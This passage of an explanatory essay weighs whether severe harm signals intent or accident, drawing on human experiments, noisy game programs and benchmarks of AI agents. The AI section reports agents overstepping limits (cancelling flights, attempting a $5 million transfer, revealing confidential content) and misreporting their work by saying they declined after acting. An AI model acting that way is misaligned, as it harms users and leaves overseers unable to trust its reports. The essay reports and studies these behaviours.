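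Friedman's alternative model assumes that the random error is in players' beliefs. Each player takes the best action given what they expect the other player to do, but those expectations vary randomly around the truth. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor changes neither the expectations nor the best response to them, so behaviour stays the same. Changing only one payoff changes behaviour because it alters how wrong a belief has to be before it leads to a mistake. When Friedman reanalysed the data of McKelvey and colleagues, this model fit the whole set of games better than quantal response did, although the two fit individual games about equally well.

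The same reasoning applies to a partner who is unsure whether the photographer has a second copy of the archive. Suppose the partner is benign, gains 1 from the disk space, and loses H if it deletes the only copy. It will delete the archive if it thinks the chance that there is no other copy is below 1/H, which is 10% when H is 10. If the archive becomes ten times more valuable and the space does not, the partner has to be 99% sure that another copy exists, so a mistaken deletion becomes less likely. If the space also becomes ten times more valuable, the threshold goes back to 10%. In this model, severe harm is evidence against an accident when the harm is large compared with what the partner stood to gain, but not merely because everything on the server is worth more.

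Friedman and Ward tested for both kinds of noise by asking people what they expected their opponent to do as well as how they would play. In both roles and in every game, raising an action's expected payoff made people more likely to choose it. But in some cases, people in one role chose the action with the lower expected payoff more than half the time, when the other action was more likely to leave them with nothing. Friedman and Ward explain this by supposing that each extra point was worth less to these players than the last. If so, an observer who measured stakes in points would have counted sensible choices as errors.

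Calculations that left out either noise in actions or noise in beliefs matched people's behaviour poorly. Noise in actions mattered more in one role, and noise in beliefs mattered more in the other. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, a related experiment, attributes roughly half of the noise in strategic behaviour to small errors in working out what the options are worth.

### How much effort a mistake is worth

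Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, tried to measure how much people adjust their attention to the stakes. They used data from 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery and were then paid for one of those choices, drawn at random. Thirty of the choices came in lists that were easy to follow because the chance of the larger prize rose steadily from one row to the next. The other 25 looked similar but took more thought.

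In Belzil and Jagelka's model, E is the probability that a student makes enough effort to choose what they prefer. Otherwise the student picks at random, so

P(choosing an option) = E × P(preferring it) + (1 − E)/2.

This is like a lapse rate of 1 − E, except that E can change with the costs and benefits of paying attention. Preferences can also waver from one question to the next, which Belzil and Jagelka call cognitive noise. They separate this noise from inattention by looking at which choices are inconsistent. A small change in someone's taste for risk will reverse only a close decision, whereas inattention can cause a mistake in any decision. Some of the easy lists ended with a choice between two certain sums, and no taste for risk could explain choosing the smaller.

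The median student nearly always made enough effort on the easy lists, but only about 60% of the time on the harder ones. This implies that inattention alone led to a wrong choice on the harder lists about 20% of the time. Belzil and Jagelka measured the stakes by the percentage difference between the lotteries' expected payoffs. Raising that difference by one standard deviation increased the chance of sufficient effort by 7% on average, while replacing a harder task with an easier one increased that chance by 30%. Fatigue reduced it slightly.

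For the median student, higher stakes helped only when the task was hard, since there was almost no inattention left to remove on the easy lists. This supports the idea behind van Damme and Weibull's model, that people decide how much care to take, but the effect was fairly modest. Task difficulty mattered more, so a confusing file system could do more than a low-value archive to make an accidental deletion plausible.

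The model assumes that cognitive noise is insensitive to stakes, so the study does not show that it is. Students who thought harder about a valuable lottery might also have become surer of what they wanted. But the results show how inattention can distort an observer's view of someone's values. When Belzil and Jagelka left effort out of the model, careless answers counted as evidence of caution, so the median student's estimated risk aversion on the harder tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.91.

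### From a few cents to an archive

The mistakes in these experiments were cheap. Lim and Neary's students earned about US$17 on average, and only two of their 200 rounds counted towards their pay. The costliest mistake in any version lost a student 80 points, or about ten US cents in expected earnings. Friedman notes that experimenters often intend laboratory games to represent real situations, but usually run them at much lower stakes. These results don't show how often the same students would err if a mistake could destroy ten years of their work.

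The photographer hoped to choose an error model from this evidence, but extending the trend to higher stakes requires already having one. Suppose people err 8% of the time when a mistake costs 5 cents and 6% of the time when it costs 10 cents. At least three models fit both rates but make different predictions at higher stakes. If each extra cent divides the odds of a mistake by the same factor, as in Boltzmann choice, people will practically never make a mistake that costs $10. If each doubling of the cost instead reduces the error rate by a quarter, they will still make a $10 mistake about 0.9% of the time. And if 5% of choices are errors regardless of cost, the error rate will never fall below 5%.

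Larger experiments might still record too few mistakes to show how the error rate changes with the value of the archive. Lim and Neary analysed 47,280 choices. Even if every one of them had put an archive at risk, an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced only about five mistakes.

Very high stakes might also change people's preferences, as well as how carefully they choose. Bhatia and Loomes cite research linking high incentives to greater risk aversion, but they warn that a change in noise can look like a change in preferences. A person under pressure might take more care, or might become flustered and take longer to make a worse decision. Results from choices worth a few cents can't show which is more common.

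The experiments also leave execution slips largely untested. A participant choosing between two lotteries has little opportunity for the kind of slip that deletes the wrong folder. If a student meant to choose a but pressed the key for b, the data would look the same as if the student had misjudged which was better. An error rate that falls as the stakes rise could therefore come entirely from better decisions. The photographer would need separate evidence to conclude that a partner makes fewer slips when the folder under the cursor is worth more.

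## Do AI agents make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more?

Many AI agents become more cautious when more is at stake, but they differ widely. The clearest evidence comes from agents judging an action rather than taking it. When researchers raise the payoffs in games, the results fit neither Boltzmann choice nor a constant error rate.

In the experiments on people, whoever made the mistake also lost the money. An AI agent usually works for a user, who bears most of the loss. If an agent takes no more care with a valuable archive than with a worthless one, its error rate may be stakes-insensitive, or it may give the user's losses so little weight that it has almost nothing at stake. Varying only the user's loss can't show which explanation is correct.

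### Errors built into the program

The easiest agents to describe are those whose errors a programmer built in. Suppose a warehouse robot learns by epsilon-greedy choice with an ε of 0.04, so that 4% of the time it picks one of its four possible moves at random. Beside a stairwell, it steps over the edge 1% of the time, whether the fall would scratch it or destroy it.

The robot can still fall less often when a fall would do more harm. Some learning algorithms, such as Sarsa, take the robot's own random moves into account when they estimate how good each square is, so a robot trained with one keeps away from the stairs if a fall is bad enough. It is just as likely to make a random move on every square, but it spends less time on squares where a random move could send it down the stairs. An observer who counted falls per month would think the errors were stakes-sensitive, even though the error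 rate per visit to those squares is constant.

Programmers usually switch this kind of exploration off when training ends, and most current AI agents run on language models, where the randomness has a different source. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, z, and the software draws a token using the Boltzmann formula, with z in place of the action's value and 1/T in place of β, where T is the temperature. Temperatures below one concentrate the choice on the most likely tokens and temperatures above one spread it out, as Foster explains in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026). At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

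z measures how well a token continues the text, according to the model's training, and not what anyone gains or loses by the outcome. So we can't conclude that language models make Boltzmann errors.

Suppose the photographer's partner is a language model about to write either "move" or "delete", and at a temperature of 1 it writes "delete" 1% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 increases that to about 9%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.01%. Making the archive a thousand times more valuable doesn't change these probabilities unless the model's input indicates the value and the model has learned to lower the score of "delete" in response.

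Training can bring the scores closer to values. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting too far from its original version. The ideal solution to that problem gives each complete answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / η),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. That is Boltzmann choice with a head start for answers the original model favoured. However, the reward is whatever score the developers used, which may punish the loss of an archive no more than the loss of a temporary file, and real training only approximates the ideal. Whether a given model's errors depend on the stakes is therefore something to test, not something to read off the formula.

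### Judging a risky action

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether language models check with a user when they should. Each scenario gives the model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs intended to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user wants generated files cleared from a folder, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Twelve pairs vary reversibility, and another twelve vary how serious a mistake would be. Ten models each judged every scenario five times.

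The first two columns of figures show how many percentage points each model's rate of choosing to act fell when the stakes rose or the action became irreversible. The last two show how often the model asked for permission when judging a proposed action, and how often it stopped to ask when doing the same tasks itself.

| Model | Fall: higher stakes | Fall: irreversible | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
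|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
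| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 20.0 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

Nine of the ten models acted less often when the stakes were higher, and all ten did so when the action was irreversible. If these choices were errors, the results would be strong evidence against a purely stakes-insensitive error model.

But 13 of the 24 pairs that vary stakes or reversibility were flawed because they also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed at all. On the clean pairs, the effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 41.7 points to 12.0, while the effect on Claude Sonnet 5 grew to 76.0 and the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 to 100. An effect of 100 points means that Opus 4.8 always acted in the low-stakes version and never in the high-stakes one. That looks more like a threshold than a smooth curve, but only 11 pairs were clean across the two features,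 so each model faced at most 55 clean high-stakes judgments. A model that never acted in 55 judgments could still act about 5% of the time.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's act rate did not change on any of the 12 stakes pairs. This may reflect caution rather than recklessness, since a model that already asks instead of acting when the stakes are low has no room to ask more often when they rise. Across all scenarios, it chose to act less often than any other model and agreed most often with the three computer-science students who labelled them. The students' majority vote was to act in only 10% of the low-stakes versions.

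Acting without asking is only an indirect measure of carelessness. When a mistake would do serious harm, asking first may be the best action, so an agent that never erred would also act without asking less often as the stakes rose. The falls in the table show that most models' choices depend on the stakes, as a stakes-sensitive error model requires, but not how often a model would delete the archive after choosing to leave it alone.

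### From judging to acting

Every model asked less often when it had to do the work itself than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious judge, went from asking 47.5% of the time to 4.2%. Pochampally can't say what caused the drop because the two settings differ in several ways. When the model does the work, it doesn't see the proposed action, has to construct its own, and reads nothing about permission, although it can always ask the user a question. The stakes effects come only from the judging setting, so a photographer who relied on them would be assuming that a model's caution as a judge carries over to when it uses the tools itself.

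The closest thing to a slip rate comes from a separate test in which the models had clear rules. When a written policy required approval, models from five families acted without it in 2 of 600 cases. In 268 further episodes, a model asked for approval and was refused, and it never took the forbidden action. Both results suggest that models rarely disobey an explicit rule outright. Neither test varied the stakes of a violation.

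In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents with working tools on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is safe to finish and the other contains a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or an action with disproportionate consequences. An agent passes the second task only if it holds back and says so.

Models refused 63.0% of tasks that would alter something and 62.0% of tasks that only called for a report, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when the task would alter something. Liu and colleagues conclude that models don't treat the prospect of a lasting change as a reason for extra restraint. This is limited evidence about stakes, because the comparison doesn't separate small losses from large ones. Renaming a file and emptying a bank account both count as altering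 something.

A category of high-stakes tasks bears more directly on the photographer's question. Claude Opus 4.7 held back from the high-stakes version in 77.5% of the task pairs whose safe version it handled correctly. The equivalent figure was 74.4% for GPT-5, 25.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and only 10.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An observer who used the same error model for all four would be badly wrong about some of them.

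In the logs, some agents also acted first and found the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 115 runs (2.6% of the total), the agent took the action or delivered the work and then said it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the tasks where it should have changed nothing. An agent's report after a deletion is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and even weaker evidence of why it did it.

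Reading the logs can help separate kinds of error. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only midway, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning, so lack of information can't explain them. In one run, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. This is hardly an execution slip, since the model carried out the steps it had set itself. But readers can't tell from the log whether the model misjudged the label's importance, which would be an error by its own values, or gave the label no weight, which would not.

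### Games with larger payoffs

Games let researchers vary the stakes more cleanly, because they can multiply every payoff without changing anything else. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other player gets 10. Each pair of models played ten rounds, with the penalties set at one-tenth, one or ten times these amounts.

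As the penalties shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large became less selfish. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded only weakly and inconsistently. When the penalties were small and the instructions were in Vietnamese, it seemed to misread the numbers and try to maximize its penalty. This decision error depends on how the stakes were written rather than on their size.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to five newer models, five languages and ten scales, with penalties from a hundredth to a thousand times the original. Over 10,000 games, every model's behaviour changed with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with cooperation rates between 37% and 45%. Grok 4.20 changed most, with rates between 27% and 91%. It mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large.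 GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less.

A simple Boltzmann model treats cooperation as an error, because defecting always saves the player 2 or 4 points within a single round. With a β of 1, it predicts that a player will cooperate almost half the time when the penalties are a hundredth of their usual size, because the choice barely affects the score, and almost never when they are a thousand times larger. Grok did roughly the reverse. An epsilon-greedy model doesn't explain this either, because it predicts that the cooperation rate won't change.

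These results don't establish that Grok makes more mistakes when penalties are larger, because cooperation can be the better choice over ten rounds if the other player returns it. Han and colleagues also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish, which may have changed what it was trying to achieve. Oddly, when no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after reading that they were selfish. The largest shifts also occurred when penalties were smallest and the prompt contained fractions, with no consistent pattern between ordinary and very large penalties. At least part of the effect may come from how models process decimals.

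### A fitted β that changes with the game

Another approach is to estimate a model's β directly, as McKelvey and Palfrey did for people. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tries this with a bluffing game. Each player sees a private number from one to six and announces that number or a higher one, and the other player can challenge it. The fitted values of β ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

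In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fitted β for GPT-4o-mini was indistinguishable from zero, as it was for every other model with usable data. A β of zero should mean random choice, yet the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. They chose consistently, but apparently in favour of the action that the fitted formula rated lower. The estimate is therefore better evidence about the formula than about the models' precision, and an observer could not rely on it to work out how rarely GPT-4o-mini makes a costly mistake.

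Sampling temperature can also change the fitted β. If a model's choice depends on one token and the token scores are proportional to the payoffs, halving the temperature doubles the fitted β, even though the model itself hasn't changed. All the games ran at a temperature of 1, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun can't separate the model's own precision from the effect of the sampling setting. They also report that their formula for the bluffing game used different payoffs from the ones the models played for.

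A constant bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well as every version of quantal response tested. Bluffing isn't an error, since a good player of this game has to bluff some of the time, so the constant rate only superficially resembles epsilon-greedy choice. GPT-4o-mini's rate also changed with the description of the game. It bluffed on about 8% of its low numbers under the original wording and about 65% under two drier versions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% throughout.

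One of the paper's corrections to its March 2026 version concerns accidental defections. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the model Kimi K2 often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded each empty answer as a defection, which accounted for 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. The first version described this pattern as well-timed strategic defection. An observer who saw only the recorded moves would have inferred that the model was shrewd and selfish, when it had actually run out of tokens.

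### The same mistake every time

Foster used a game with two players, Row and Column, in which Row wins more when their choices match and Column wins more when they don't. If both players are in equilibrium, raising Row's prize for the match that requires choosing Top should not change how often Row chooses Top. But when they reasoned before answering, all six models tested chose Top more often after the prize was raised. With the prize at eight times the base amount, they chose it 95% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment. This isn't clearly a mistake, because Top earns more on average whenever Column plays the matching move more than one time in eight.

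Multiplying all the prizes by ten is a better test of whether stakes matter. It changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points, and the changes showed no trend. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey found much the same in people. But nobody paid the models, and a language model may not treat a $1,000 prize that exists only in a prompt as worth ten times as much as a $100 one.

With reasoning switched on, the models' answers to a given prompt were close to deterministic, which is the experiment's most useful result for the photographer. For 65 of the 72 prompt versions with the two larger prizes, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, most models almost always chose the one listed first. When told to pick one of two letters with unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 attempts.

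A benign program with a 1% error rate could therefore delete the archive on one run in a hundred in every situation, or on every run in one situation out of a hundred. Running the program again after a loss would help to tell these apart. The second case is worse for anyone who uses many copies. If a particular folder name triggers the deletion, every copy that encounters that name will make the same mistake, and the repeated harm will look deliberate.

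*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this difference by splitting a model's errors into bias, which recurs when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of errors the longer models spent reasoning and acting. Foster's choices were brief and his prompts closed, so the two results are compatible. Long agentic tasks may well produce more one-off accidents than a choice between two letters. But the split does not show whether errors depend on the stakes, because a model could make random errors only when little is at stake, or keep repeating the same high-stakes error.

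### Which error model to use for which agent

For Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, the evidence favours a stakes-sensitive model. Both responded strongly to stakes and reversibility, and the effect of stakes grew on the clean pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, the two GPT-OSS models and Qwen 3.6 probably fit this model too, though it is uncertain how much of their response would remain on clean pairs. The GPT-OSS models responded much less to whether an action could be undone, so an observer should hesitate to assume that they take special care with permanent deletions.

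GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash show weaker sensitivity to stakes. There is no evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is sensitive to them, so it is safer to assume that its error rate stays constant, even if its general caution as a judge really explains the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely held back from high-stakes tasks, so if it was the partner, the severity of the harm should be treated as only weak evidence against an accident.

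None of these results supports Boltzmann choice with a fixed β, under which severe errors almost never happen. The token sampler has no direct access to the stakes, fitted values of β don't carry over from one game to another, and larger payoffs often leave behaviour unchanged or change it in the wrong direction. For the stakes-sensitive models, adding a lapse rate is more defensible, but the data constrain that rate only loosely. The 268 episodes in which no model took a forbidden action are compatible with a true rate from zero to about 1.4%. If the photographer starts with the original 1% suspicion of hostility and considers only benign and hostile partners, an error rate of 1.4% would put the probability of hostility after a deletion at about 41%, compared with 99% for a rate of one in 10,000.

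## How do people and programs treat harm that may be accidental?

People often punish harm they know was accidental, but they decide whether to keep a partner mainly by what the partner intended. Successful programs for repeated games tend to forgive a single bad move and respond if more follow. In nearly all of these games, mistakes happen at a fixed rate however much harm they do, so the results show how people and programs respond to a possible accident, but not whether they expect more harmful accidents to be rarer.

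### Punishing or leaving

*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) used dice to separate intention from outcome. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. With the selfish die, the roller kept all the money on four of the six faces, split it evenly on one, and gave it all to the other player on one. The fair die usually led to an even split, and the generous die usually led to the other player getting the money. The other player could then add or subtract up to $9 from the roller's earnings at no cost. The choice of die showed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results.

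Thirty pairs played, and each responder decided in advance how to respond to each of the nine combinations of die and result. A selfish result lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with an even split. Choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Eleven responders based their responses on the result alone, 14 on both the result and the die, and none on the die alone.

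These responders already knew which die the roller had chosen, so they were not treating a bad outcome as evidence of bad intent. Some of the effect came from a dislike of unequal shares. When the roller had to use a die that made all three results equally likely, a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. But that is only about half the effect in the main game, and Cushman and colleagues conclude that people hold others accountable for bad results they partly controlled, whether or not they intended them.

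The photographer is deciding whether to keep sharing a server, which is different from deciding on a fine. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) compared the two kinds of decision in a simpler game. A roller divided $4 using either a selfish die, which gave the roller everything two-thirds of the time and otherwise split the money, or a fair die with the opposite odds. Some responders could then reward or punish the roller by adding or subtracting up to $2. Others could stay with the same roller or switch to a new one. Of the 31 who could punish or reward, 14 took account of the die and 14 of the result. Of the 31 who could leave, 24 took account of the die and 8 of the result.

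Judging by intent makes sense when choosing a partner, because a person's intentions predict their future behaviour better than their luck does. Martin and Cushman explain punishing accidents as a way of teaching, since someone who suffers for a bad result has a reason to avoid it next time, even if they meant well. The researchers admit that this makes little sense in their own game, where a roller who had chosen the fair die could have done nothing better. They suggest that people carry over an impulse that is useful elsewhere.

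A fine gives the partner more to lose, so it can prevent accidents only if the partner makes fewer mistakes when its own stakes are higher. If the partner errs at a fixed rate, the photographer's fines won't make accidents less likely.

### The benefit of the doubt

Outside the laboratory, people can seldom see what another person chose. Cox and Deck (2006), in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, recreated this uncertainty in a trust game. A first mover could end the game with $10 each or trust a second mover with a larger sum. The second mover could cooperate, keeping $25 and giving the first mover $15, or keep the whole $40. A computer reversed the first mover's decision 25% of the time, so a second mover who got to choose could not be sure that the first mover had trusted them. The possible accident was a kindness rather than a harm, but the second mover still had to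 infer whether it was intended.

Second movers cooperated 55% of the time, compared with 64% in the game without reversals and 34% when the first mover had made no choice. Cox and Deck conclude that people give others the benefit of the doubt. The second movers may instead have discounted the kindness by the chance that it was a mistake. If they expected half of all first movers to choose trust, Bayes' rule would put the chance that the trust was genuine at 75%. A group that cooperated 64% of the time after genuine trust and 34% otherwise would then cooperate about 56% of the time. Only 20 second movers got to choose, which is too few to tell the explanations apart.

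The reversals affected first movers more. Only 34% of them chose to trust, compared with 50% in the game without reversals. They seem to have expected less understanding than they would have received.

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to study longer relationships. In each round, a player could cooperate by giving up 2 points so that the partner received 8, or 3 in another version of the game. After each round, the same pair had a seven in eight chance of playing again. In two groups, each intended move had a one in eight chance of being switched to its opposite. One of these groups saw both what their partner had intended and what happened, while the other saw only what happened. A third group played without errors. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

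| Partner's benefit | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 8 points | 75% | 59% | 78% |

When players could see intentions, errors did little or no damage to cooperation. If a partner's intended and actual moves differed, the player's next move matched the intended one 82% of the time. Players paid much more attention to intent than in the dice game. Rand and colleagues point out that a player who wants only money has no reason to consider intentions in a single encounter, but in a repeated game, forgiving an accident can keep a profitable relationship going.

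Some players still cared about outcomes. When cooperation was worth less, about 15% followed a punitive strategy that counted accidental defections against the partner but gave no credit for accidental cooperation. When it was worth more, about 19% forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by mistake. The value of cooperation also mattered when intentions were hidden. Of the strategies that began by cooperating, 81% overlooked a partner's first defection in the 8-point version, but only 31% did in the 3-point version.

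If the photographer thinks the loss was probably an accident, they might therefore forgive it because the server is valuable, or leave because another loss would be ruinous. Neither decision shows exactly how likely they think an accident is.

In all of these games, the experimenters set the error rate and told the players what it was. The players never had to decide whether a more harmful act was less likely to be a mistake, so evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere.

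### Does a worse outcome seem more intentional?

Several studies have varied the severity of a harm and asked people directly about intent. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) gave French judges a story about a mayor who approves a new road after hearing that it will harm the environment. The mayor says he doesn't care at all about the environment. In one version, construction temporarily disturbs some animals, and in the other it kills them and the damage is permanent. The judges were more inclined to say that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally when the harm was worse.

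Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 law students and 80 laypeople. On a seven-point scale, the law students' average rating of intent rose from 4.20 in the mild version to 4.95 in the severe one, and the laypeople's rose from 4.48 to 6.00. But five of the 41 law students who read the mild version had rejected the claim that the harm was intentional because they thought there was no harm. Without those five, the mild version's average was 4.50, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The same correction removed only one layperson and left the laypeople's result unchanged.

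The effect on intent seems fragile in other work too. Neither legal experts nor laypeople showed it in a later experiment with a wider gap between the harms. Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments with 1,446 participants for *Are Bad People More Culpable?* and describe the effects of severity as "limited and inconsistent". Moral character affected judgments much more consistently. Participants thought a company director had caused a harmful side effect more intentionally if the director was morally bad than if the director was morally good.

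Severity has a more consistent effect on blame and responsibility. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three fictional hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events stayed the same across versions, but the outcome for the patient was little or no harm, severe harm, or death. On a five-point scale, the average rating of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.16 for severe harm and 3.25 for death. Forty participants recommended something punitive when the patient was largely unharmed, and 62 did when the patient died. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was hardly changed.

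Only 41 of the participants were experts in patient safety or investigation. They held the staff less responsible overall than the other participants did, and the outcome influenced their judgments less, though it still had an effect. Lea and colleagues didn't ask whether the staff had meant any harm, so their results are about responsibility for a mistake, not suspicion of malice.

Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, tested how the severity of harm affects the importance of intent. In one of their stories, a man either believes that a restaurant's tuna is fresh or knows that it isn't, and his colleagues get either diarrhoea or a life-threatening infection from eating it. Severe outcomes brought more blame. When participants judged as bystanders, the statistical weight of intent in their blame fell from 0.53 for minor outcomes to 0.33 for severe ones. When they imagined being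 the victim, the outcome affected blame more than intent did at both levels of severity, and severity did not significantly change the weight of intent. As the victim, the photographer may therefore blame the partner severely while still believing that the deletion was an accident.

### When is severity evidence of intent?

A stakes-sensitive error model assumes that benign partners make more harmful mistakes less often, so greater harm can be a good reason for greater suspicion. But this reasoning applies only to harm that the partner could foresee, since people can't take more care to avoid a danger they have no reason to expect.

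Suppose the photographer did have a second copy of the archive at home, and the partner knew about it. The partner deletes the copy on the server, and the following night a fire destroys the one at home. The photographer has lost ten years of work, but the copy on the server was a duplicate when the partner deleted it. Every error model gives the deletion the same probability with or without the fire. If the fire makes the photographer more suspicious of the partner, that is outcome bias, which means giving a decision's outcome too much weight when judging the decision.

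The hospital scenarios are close to this case. In every version, the staff acted the same way, with the same information and the same reason to be careful. An observer can sometimes learn from a death that a mistake was more dangerous than it seemed, but here the investigation had already described the contributing factors. The higher responsibility ratings therefore look like outcome bias, although the difference between little harm and death was only about a quarter of a point.

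The mayor, by contrast, knew how bad the harm would be. If a road is worth 1 to him and he accepts damage of 2 for it, he must count that damage at less than half its full value. If he accepts damage of 10, he must count it at less than a tenth. Greater severity can therefore be evidence that he cares less about others, even without an error model, because he made no mistake. In this story, though, he says in both versions that he doesn't care at all, so readers can infer little more from the severity.

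Foreseeable severity can also justify more blame for harm the photographer still considers an accident. A partner who knew the archive was irreplaceable had more reason to check the folder name, so failing to check was more negligent. But a lapse rate limits how far severity can raise suspicion. If the photographer's suspicion keeps rising steeply however bad the harm gets, the photographer is either assuming that lapses almost never happen or showing outcome bias.

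### A program that waits before it judges

Computer scientists have built the distinction between accident and intention into programs for the noisy prisoner's dilemma. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) studies a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, and neither player learns when this has happened. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, does badly under these conditions. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations.

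Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy, works as follows.

1. It sorts rounds into four situations, according to what each player did in the round before. At the start it assumes that the partner is playing tit-for-tat.
2. Once the partner has made the same move several times running in one situation, the program records a firm rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". Where it has no firm rule, it estimates the chance of cooperation from past moves and gives recent ones more weight.
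3. If the partner breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule and starts a count. Meanwhile it plays as though the partner had not changed.
4. If the partner follows the rule the next time the situation arises, the count returns to zero. The program has treated the departure as noise.
5. If the departures continue past a set limit, the program treats them as a change in the partner's behaviour and learns new rules. It keeps the old ones provisionally, since some may still hold, and drops them if later moves contradict them.

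Throughout, the program chooses its own moves by searching ahead for the ones that should earn most against its current model of the partner.

Au and Nau made the program this patient to avoid mistaking noise for a real change in its partner's behavior. With 10% noise, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing at least two errors in a row, so a program that reacted after two unexpected moves would often be wrong. The most successful version set the limit at four and counted only a fifth consecutive unexpected move as a real change. The chance that noise alone would cause errors in all five moves of a given run is 1 in 100,000.

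Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, and seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, with an average of 408.0 points per game. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2, and a more forgiving variant that retaliates only after two defections in a row came 30th with 388.4. Each of the two programs that finished above Au and Nau's best version had 19 helper programs that gave up points to raise its score. In a longer account, *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), they report that their program would have won if each of these teams had been limited to ten programs.

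The noise in this tournament is stakes-insensitive, because every move is equally likely to flip. So is the program's count, which adds one for each departure regardless of how much either player lost by it. This suits a game in which the victim of a single defection loses at most 4 points. The program can tolerate four defections while it gathers evidence, but the photographer can't wait to see whether the partner deletes the archive four more times. Au and Nau acknowledge that patience can be exploited even in the game, because a partner that defects only occasionally can pass its defections off as noise.

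The method also works less well when partners change their behaviour often. In *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, Au, Kraus and Nau (2007) attached a simpler filter to programs written by 37 students. The filter immediately treated any departure from an established rule as noise. In Chicken, where two players do worst if neither gives way, 71% of its corrections were right. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, only 59% were right, apparently because the programs switched patterns of play more often. So even with a known error rate of 10%, about four in ten of the moves that the filter treated as accidents in that game were deliberate changes.

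Chicken also shows how artificial the noise is. A player who mistakenly fails to give way gains 1 point if the other player gives way and loses 3 points if the other player doesn't. A stakes-sensitive agent would make this mistake less often in the second case, but in the tournament it happened 10% of the time in both.

### Programs that infer a partner's motives

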